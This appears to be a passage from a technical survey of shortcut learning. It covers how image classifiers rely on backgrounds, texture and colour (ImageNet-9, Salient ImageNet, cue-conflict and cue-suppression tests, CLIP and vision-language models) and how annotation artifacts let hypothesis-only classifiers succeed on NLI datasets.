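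Among the networks of 2020, the gap was 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone but tended to have smaller gaps. They apparently extracted more information from the background but made fewer errors because of it.

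Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, some background could make the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds. They also concluded that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify 35% of the images, because it was right on the original but wrong on the Mixed-Rand version. That figure is probably too high, because a Mixed-Rand image usually has a misleading background, which is worse than having none, and pasting alone lowered this network's accuracy by 12 points.

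Training on Mixed-Rand images eliminated the gap, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate the same idea. They train a small network to find the object, fill the hole it leaves, and paste objects onto random backgrounds during training. On Waterbirds without any conflict examples, worst-group accuracy was about 92%, compared with 33% for standard training.

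Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-9 to test last-layer retraining. They took a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to ordinary photographs of the nine classes. The model correctly classified about 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds, so its feature extractor encoded some objects that the model misclassified when the background changed. Fitting the last layer to Mixed-Rand images, which have random backgrounds, raised both figures and reduced accuracy on the original photographs only slightly. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%.

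After retraining, the share of Mixed-Rand predictions that matched the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues describe these as cases where the prediction matched the background and not the object, but 14.8% is higher than the network's 14% error rate. The count probably includes images whose random background came from the object's own class, about one in nine. If so, even a network that ignored backgrounds would match the background's class about 11% of the time, and retraining removed almost all of the excess above that level.

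### Degrees of mismatch

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the degree of mismatch between object and background, whereas in ImageNet-9 every background from another class counts as equally wrong. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and pasted in cut-out objects from 918 classes. They measured how far each inserted object was from the original by comparing the weights that the last layers of ten trained classifiers give to the two classes. Classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as close.

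Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the farthest pairs. When the picture contained no object, six representative models still named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. The models recognised objects 12 to 16 percentage points less often on plain backgrounds than in the original photographs.

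The steady decline depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. Against some backgrounds, objects even became easier to recognise the less they belonged there. This was more common with human surroundings than with nature scenes, and the reason is unknown.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 75,000 of the composite images. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object, but the summary vector used for classification did not. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that switched to the second-ranked class when the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule.

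Most of the decline with distance came from other errors, in which few patches indicated the object. This differs from the Waterbirds experiments, where the extractor encoded the bird well and most of the problem was in the last layer. But the patch analysis uses only the last layer's classes to interpret each patch, so it could miss information about the object that the network stores in another form.

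### Salient ImageNet

Cutting objects out of images tests for spurious features that researchers already suspect. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, looked for ones that nobody had thought of, such as the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

They began with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Its last layer receives the outputs of 2,048 neurons. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is

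$$\bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average output over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the neuron's weight in that class's logit. The product is the average size of the neuron's term in the logit. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and neuron.

For each pair, crowd workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps showing where the activation came from. They also saw copies altered to activate the neuron even more, which help when a heatmap covers two things, such as a cougar and the wires of its cage. Five workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. In 160 of the 1,160 pairs, the majority chose a separate object or the background, so the feature counted as spurious.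 Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such feature.

Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps as masks for many more images, 65 for each pair. To check that a neuron still responded to the same thing, they showed workers the images that activated it most and least strongly. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers said that both sets showed the same feature. The final dataset contains 52,521 images with masks for core features, spurious features or both.

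The 160 spurious pairs are 14% of the total, but this does not mean 14% of the evidence ImageNet networks use is spurious. The figure weights every neuron equally, and Singla and Feizi chose the classes partly for their unusually high or low accuracy. Spurious features were also more common among the fourth and fifth neurons than among the first three, so a longer list would probably contain more of them.

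The method cannot detect cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender, because a heatmap cannot single them out. It also misses any cue that ordinary networks use but the specially trained network does not. It works poorly for neurons that respond to both the object and its surroundings, because it gives each neuron a single label.

### Disturbing the object or its surroundings

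Once there are masks for both, one can disturb the object and its surroundings separately and compare the effects. Singla and Feizi do this by adding random noise $z$ to an image $x$:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The mask $m$ has values between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The experiments used $\sigma = 0.25$, at which people can still recognise what the image shows. In one example, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of a set of photographs of drakes. Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

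Averaged over many classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi infer that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. This conclusion is too strong, because the two averages come from partly different sets of images. Noise also adds its own texture, which may be more disruptive on smooth water than on feathers. And when only a drake's head is noisy, the network can still use the rest of the bird to classify the image.

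Kang and colleagues use an index for vision transformers, described in the section on shares, that divides the average effect of removing a patch outside the object's box by the average effect of removing one inside it. A second version uses the largest effects instead of the averages, which makes it better at catching a small but strong cue, such as a watermark, that averaging dilutes. The table gives the mean of each version for 26,317 ImageNet photographs that three networks all classified correctly. The networks have the same architecture but were trained differently.

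| Training | Average index | Maximum index |
|---|---|---|
| With labels throughout | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO (first learns without labels, from the outputs of a teacher network) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MAE (first learns without labels, by filling in missing parts of images) | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Networks can therefore give the same correct answers while relying on the surroundings to different degrees.

The surroundings can contribute more in total than the object even when the average index is below 1. If the box covers 60 of the 196 patches and the index is 0.54, an outside patch matters on average about half as much as an inside patch. But the effects of the 136 outside patches add up to 1.22 times those of the inside patches, or 55% of the total.

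The average version agreed with a noise-based index on 59.5% to 79.5% of photographs, and the maximum version agreed with it on 62.9% to 77.3%. These rates are less impressive than they look, because two unrelated tests that each put 80% of photographs below 1 would agree on 68% of photographs by chance.

The boxes themselves cause some of the high scores. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box surrounds only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. Using exact outlines instead of boxes usually changed the index by less than 0.05.

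### What masking adds to an image

Blacking out parts of an image can greatly distort a classifier's predictions, an effect called missingness bias. In examples from Kang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified a partly blacked-out brambling (a finch) as a crossword puzzle and a partly blacked-out hen as a spotlight. Vision transformers that skipped the missing patches still classified both birds correctly.

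The hole left by removing an object can also reveal what the object was. In the ImageNet-9 table, accuracy is 56% when a black silhouette replaces the object but only 34% when a black rectangle does. The silhouette shows the object's shape, but the rectangle also hides more of the background, which may explain part of the gap. Even a rectangle's size is informative. Xiao and colleagues trained one network only on objects against black, and although it had never seen a natural background, it scored about 23% on the background-only images, twice the rate for guessing.

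A neural network can fill the hole left by a removed object more realistically, but one that has often seen insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with another insect. Xiao and colleagues avoided neural networks for this reason. Bersch and colleagues used one, but a person supervised each image and rejected poor results.

The best safeguard is a comparison image with the same flaws, such as Mixed-Same. Statistical controls can also help. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy still declined with distance after they controlled for the inserted object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it.

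### Models trained on images and text

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text for each class and chooses the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples of the task. In early tests, CLIP seemed less affected by spurious features than networks trained on ImageNet. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had usually designed those tests around ImageNet networks.

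Wang and colleagues built a test, CounterAnimal, from natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal. One group of photographs shows the animals against common backgrounds and the other against unusual but plausible ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives the example of polar bears on grass. CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet networks were less affected. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical argument that CLIP's training objective provides no extra robustness, though larger models and better training data helped.

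This comparison may be unfair in the opposite direction. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that the two groups were divided using CLIP's own accuracy, which would make CLIP look worse than models that had no part in the selection. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, in a test that included 50 known quirks of ImageNet. A test may therefore make one kind of model seem more robust because it targets the other kind's weaknesses.

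The background also explains only part of the drop on CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap between the two groups remained even with grey backgrounds and cropped images. Agarwal and colleagues examined individual errors by blocking CLIP's access to clusters of similar patches and measuring how much the match with the predicted class weakened. They called an error background-driven if the most important patches lay mainly outside the animal.

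CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, respectively, were background-driven. By this count, the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The count may be too low, because when two species look almost equally likely, a small contribution from the background can change which one CLIP predicts, even though the heatmap is centred on the animal.

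Agarwal and colleagues also made their own dataset, COVAR, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy on these images averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, with large differences between classes. COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so some of this drop may come from the editing.

Newer models also have trouble with unusual backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tested three models on Waterbirds without training them on it:

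| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 86.5% |

Not all of the errors are due to backgrounds. Always answering "landbird" would be right 78% of the time on this test set, so CLIP and SAM 3 seem to have had trouble with the two categories themselves. Qwen3-VL did much better overall, but despite the instruction, its accuracy on its worst group was still 16 points below its overall accuracy.

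Vision-language models differ in how they respond to context. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly without the background but only 62% in the full scene, while InternVL did better with the background. A full scene may contain other things that a model could name, so LLaVA's lower accuracy there could come from naming those things rather than from a learned link between object and setting.

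### When the background is fair evidence

People also use context to recognise objects, especially blurred or distorted ones, as Xiao and colleagues note. In some ImageNet photographs, a ping-pong ball fits inside one of the image's 196 patches, and a network that did not use the table and the players as context would often miss it.

The bird example can show how much weight the background deserves. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that, within each class, a bird's appearance does not depend on its background. The best possible classifier then adds two terms:

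$$z = \log\frac{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{waterbird})}{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{landbird})} \;\pm\; \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The sign is positive for water and negative for land, and $p$ is the correlation strength. At 95%, the background term has a magnitude of 2.94. If a clearly visible mallard looks 1,000 times more likely to be a waterbird than a landbird, the first term is 6.9, which outweighs the background term even in a forest. If the bird is a distant shape that looks only five times more likely to be a waterbird, the first term is 1.6, and a forest background outweighs it. "Landbird" is then the better guess, although it will sometimes be wrong.

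Relying on the background is a fault when it overrides a clearly visible object, or when the background predicts the object less reliably in use than it did in the training data. If bird and background match only half of the time, the classifier should give the background no weight, but a network trained on images where they match 95% of the time will still use it.

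## Texture, shape and colour in image classification

Texture is part of an object, unlike the background. Stripes are good evidence for a zebra, and in some tasks texture is the core feature. Texture becomes a shortcut when a network uses it to classify an object whose shape clearly indicates a different class. Estimates of how heavily networks depend on texture have varied greatly with the measurement method.

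### The cue-conflict test

Researchers generally used to think that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For that image, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat.

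Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, covering 16 classes such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. All four networks in the study classified every one of these images correctly. The researchers then combined photographs with texture images in pairs by *style transfer*, which adjusts a new image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of the photograph at each location, and the correlations between its channels, averaged over all locations, resemble those of the texture image. Averaging discards position, so the texture image contributes its patterns but not its layout.

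This produced 1,280 images, of which 1,200 combine two different classes. The *shape bias* is

$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the network assigns to the shape's class and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that it assigns to the texture's class. Answers that match neither cue do not count.

People took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then clicking on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. On the conflict images, participants chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

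Other papers report slightly different scores for ResNet-50. One possible reason is that some pool all images, while *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the median of the classes' scores.

### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet caused the bias towards texture, because a network can do well on it without using the shape of whole objects. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels has the right class among its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels the figure is 70.0%, and for an ordinary ResNet-50 it is 92.9%.

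Researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, a network limited to 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on the stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

Kirichenko and colleagues later tested how much of this change requires learning new features. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer on stylised images. The table compares the result with networks in which every layer was trained.

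| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Trained on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Trained on both, then on ordinary photographs again (Shape-ResNet) | 20.5% | 76.8% |
| New last layer fitted to stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer fitted to both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

The fixed extractor was not trained on stylised images, so it must already have encoded the shape information that the new last layer used. The rise in shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% may overstate how much, because shape bias also rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 11 points. The last row is better evidence, because shape bias rose by 9 points while accuracy fell by only 1.5. Still, retraining the last layer produced only about a fifth of the change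 that full training on stylised images did. The last layer accounts for less of the texture bias than of the background bias in Waterbirds.

Shape-ResNet's shape bias is no higher than that of the ordinary network, yet it is more accurate on ImageNet and is a better starting point for object detection, where shape should help. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it has good shape features but a last layer that gives more weight to texture.

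### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images and the test that uses them. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to choose by shape. The test also forces a choice between shape and texture, so it cannot detect reliance on colour.

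Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. To weaken shape, they cut the photograph into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3×3 grid disrupts the overall layout, which they call global shape, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object, or local shape. For texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but leaves strong edges. For colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale.

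Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 classes. This time the people chose from a list of class names. The table gives the accuracy of the people and six of the networks on the altered photographs, as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
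| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. This reliance depends partly on training, since the same ResNet-50 design, trained with a modern recipe of more epochs and heavier image augmentation, kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Colour mattered least for nearly every network.

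The scoring was stricter for networks than for people. A network was marked correct only if it assigned more than half of the total probability to the correct class, whereas people just picked a class. Accepting the network's top class instead raises the 28% score to 36% but doesn't change the ranking of the cues. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may contain unusually clear cues.

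The network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, it kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and 24% when local shape was disrupted. It relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which people would probably also recognise by their surfaces.

### Whether "local shape" is another name for texture

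The two papers' titles contradict each other more than their findings do, and the findings disagree about local rather than global shape. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more to networks than *global* shape. Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from smoothed texture (20%) than from disrupted global shape (17%), which fits that claim.

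A network that simply added the evidence from shape and texture could not produce both sets of results. Suppose an object's shape adds 2 to the score of its class and its texture adds 3. Texture then wins every conflict between the two. Removing the shape from an ordinary photograph leaves the texture's 3 points unopposed, so the network should still classify it correctly. Yet the standard ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape. At least one of the tests must therefore change more than the cue it is meant to change.

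Part of the explanation is that the two papers define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and it may contain small shapes. Their "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that recognised a bottle by its outline would count as having followed texture. Burgert and colleagues treat such contours as local shape, and a 6×6 grid cuts through many of them. The conflict test therefore counted some of what they call local shape as texture, although neither paper measures how much.

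Shuffling also adds straight borders between pieces of the image that do not belong together. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window, which is large enough for good accuracy on ImageNet, fits inside a single cell at only about 2% of positions. Even if a network used only windows of this size, nearly all of them would contain a false border.

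Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the borders by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled photograph onto the unshuffled original. On an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its original accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after full shuffling, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling, so they could account for only about a seventh of its loss. The lines also interrupt real contours, so not all of their effect is an artifact.

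Full shuffling hurt the modern ResNet-50 far less than the other one (34% left, against 7%), probably because the modern one is better at recognising objects from separate pieces. Modern recipes might also accustom a network to false borders, since they often paste a rectangle from one photograph into another. That is a less likely explanation, because the grid lines in this control hurt both networks almost equally (54% and 55% left).

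The alterations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well edges match those of the original image. By these measures, the filter left 52% of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. The figures of 80% and 28% therefore compare a mild reduction of texture with a severe disruption of shape. The texture measure is capped at 100%, so it would not show any fine detail that the false borders add.

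Even with perfect alterations, the two tests would measure different things. The conflict test measures *preference*, or which cue determines the answer when the cues conflict, while suppression measures *dependence*, or how far accuracy falls without a cue. People followed shape in 96% of conflict decisions but kept 96.5% of their accuracy when shuffling disrupted global shape. The cues in an ordinary photograph are redundant, so people can do without either global shape or fine texture.

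People may also prefer shape partly because they often cannot identify the texture. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the conflict images, participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

### Showing each cue on its own

The shape-bias ratio does not measure how well a network recognises shape or texture. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture with separate images and gives a score for each.

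The study uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each class has 300 images. A shape image shows, in white on black, the contours that remain after the object is isolated and its interior blurred. A texture image is a rearrangement of patches of several sizes, cut from inside the object and away from its outline. People identified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

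The score uses the network's full ranking of classes. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct class for image $i$, the network's *sensitivity* to a cue is the average of the reciprocal ranks over that cue's $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

An image adds 1 to the sum if its correct class is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and 1/100 if it is ranked hundredth. Ordinary accuracy would count the last two equally as failures. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

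By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The sensitivities Kim and colleagues list give 0.50. The next table shows how training changes the network's sensitivities and includes its shape bias on the old test for comparison.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Old shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
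| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| The same, then ordinary images again (Shape-ResNet) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The modern recipe, apparently the one Burgert and colleagues tested, made the network much better at recognising both shapes and textures. The old score fell slightly. Shape-ResNet also recognises shapes better than the standard network, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues' guess about Shape-ResNet.

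A network can have a high shape bias by the old measure and still recognise shapes poorly. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. In its strongest form, it more than tripled the old shape bias while making the network worse at recognising both cues. When Kim and colleagues stored ResNets' numbers with less and less precision, the old shape bias also rose as accuracy and sensitivity to both cues fell.

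Across 32 ways of training a ResNet-50, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. The same was true among versions of two large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that shape and texture compete for a fixed amount of the network's capacity.

When the design of a convolutional network changes, greater sensitivity to shape seems to come with less sensitivity to texture. A network limited to 9-pixel patches has a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, while the very deep ResNet-152 has 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture. Kim and colleagues link this to the *receptive field*, the area of the image that can affect a single unit. Networks with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less to texture.

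In REFINED-BIAS, the shape images and the texture images show different classes, so a preference of 0.5 does not mean that a network weighs the two cues equally. Harder texture images would lower the number even if the network stayed the same. Comparing networks on the same images is more reliable.

The results also depend on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues checked their test using four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape. All four raised the measured preference for shape, but none produced a statistically significant change when the researchers repeated the check on classes without a distinctive shape or texture. Because each image contains only one cue, a high sensitivity means that the network can use that cue alone, but it may still give the cue little weight in a photograph that contains both.

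### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The ranking of the cues changes with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, then weakened each cue as before. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the network's accuracy on unaltered images, because the datasets have different numbers of classes.

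For photographs, disrupting local shape reduced networks' accuracy the most, while smoothing texture or removing colour had little effect. When two cues were weakened at once, networks did best with only shape intact, worse with only texture, and barely better than guessing with only colour.

Medical networks depended more on colour. Removing it greatly reduced accuracy on most datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing texture moderately reduced accuracy on tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on skin lesions and retinas. The retina result is uncertain because that network was only 57.5% accurate on unaltered images.

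Networks trained on satellite images depended most on texture. Classes such as farmland and residential areas have no characteristic outline, and one part of a field looks much like another. Removing colour also clearly reduced performance, probably because colour varies with the type of land cover.

Some of the difference comes from pretraining. In the main comparison, the photograph networks started from ImageNet weights, except for the one trained on ImageNet itself, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Starting the satellite networks from ImageNet weights reduced the damage from removing texture or colour by up to 20% and increased the damage from disrupting shape by up to 7%. The patterns stayed broadly the same.

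These tests cannot distinguish core cues from spurious ones. The colour of a stained blood cell may indicate its type or which laboratory stained the sample. A network that relied on colour for either reason would lose accuracy on greyscale images. Separating the two uses would require images in which the stain varies independently of the cell type.

### Models trained with language

In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP was the model closest to people, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. Its training on captions may not be the reason, because it also learned from about 400 million images, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet. DeiT, a vision transformer trained without captions, kept 73.0%. Kim and colleagues found that DINOv2, which learned from images alone, favoured shape just as OpenCLIP did.

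Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested copies of one CLIP model saved at different points in its training. Its preference for texture on the conflict images was strong in the early epochs and then declined, while its accuracy on ordinary images kept rising. One would expect this if texture is the more available feature and the network learns it first. However, the model could give only two answers for each image, the shape's class or the texture's class, so its early preference may include many cases where it recognised neither.

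*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of language, because its networks all learn from the same labelled images. In one method, a language model turns a description of each class into a vector, and an extra loss term encourages the network's representations of two images to be as similar as the vectors for their classes. In the other, image features pass through a frozen block of a language model before the last layer. Both methods made networks classify conflict images more often by shape and less often by texture. The frozen block also adds a transformer layer and requires a different optimiser, so language may not explain all of its effect.

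Reducing reliance on texture did not remove other shortcuts. On Gowda and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land was 12.5% with ordinary training, 18.2% with the class descriptions and 20.2% with the frozen block. The networks relied slightly more on the bird but still mostly on the background.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also receive instructions about which cue to use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested many such models on the conflict images. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Five models in the LLaVA family had a shape bias within about 4 points of that of the CLIP encoder that supplies their visual input, so much of their preference probably comes from that encoder. Rewording the prompt moved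 one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little loss of accuracy, but even 72% is far below the human shape bias of 96%.

More recent models respond to instructions about some cues but hardly at all to instructions about others. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven other kinds of conflict and tested current open models on them, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. One kind combines the low spatial frequencies of one photograph (its coarse forms) with the high frequencies of another (its edges and fine detail). This differs from a conflict between shape and texture, though the two are related, because a sharp outline also needs high frequencies. People chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time. Gemma 4 models tended to choose the high-frequency object, and most Qwen3.5 models tended to choose the low-frequency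 one.

When asked to name the object on the left, or the one that overlaid text names, a model almost always did so. Asking for the coarse or the fine object had much less effect. For example, when asked for the coarse (low-frequency) object, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model chose it 57% of the time, up from 44%. Simple linear classifiers could only weakly recover several of the cues that were hard to prompt for from the visual information that reaches the language model, so the model had little information about those cues to use when following a prompt.

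They then trained a few extra input vectors for the vision encoder, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. With these vectors, models followed the requested frequency band, or the requested foreground or background object, 87% to 99% of the time, while prompts had reached at most 68% on the same models. The frozen encoder could therefore extract these cues, but it normally passed too little of them on to the language model.

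## Annotation artifacts and other surface cues in text classification

Core and spurious features in text often share the same words, so they are harder to separate than a bird and the lake behind it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in natural language inference (NLI), the MultiNLI task. An NLI classifier decides whether one sentence, the *premise*, implies or contradicts another, the *hypothesis*.

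### How crowd workers leave cues

SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, takes its premises from photo captions. A crowd worker read each caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI extends the method to premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest that workers used recipes to write hypotheses quickly, and call the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts*. For example, one caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral hypothesis gave the woman a motive, providing for her family, and the contradiction said that she was "not" taking money for the sticks.

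| Label | Typical words | Likely recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | Replace a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favourite, because | Add a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Negate the premise or describe something incompatible |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably appears in contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs. Annotators may have taken some of their strategies from the guidelines. In the guidelines' example, the caption described two dogs running through a field, the entailment sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

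Hypothesis length is also a cue in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailed.

### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

To measure how well these cues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network that processes the words in order.

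| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two-thirds of SNLI, but some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If the hypothesis fully reveals the label in some pairs and reveals nothing about it in the others, an accuracy of 67.0% means that it reveals the label in about half of SNLI. The same calculation gives 29% for MultiNLI.

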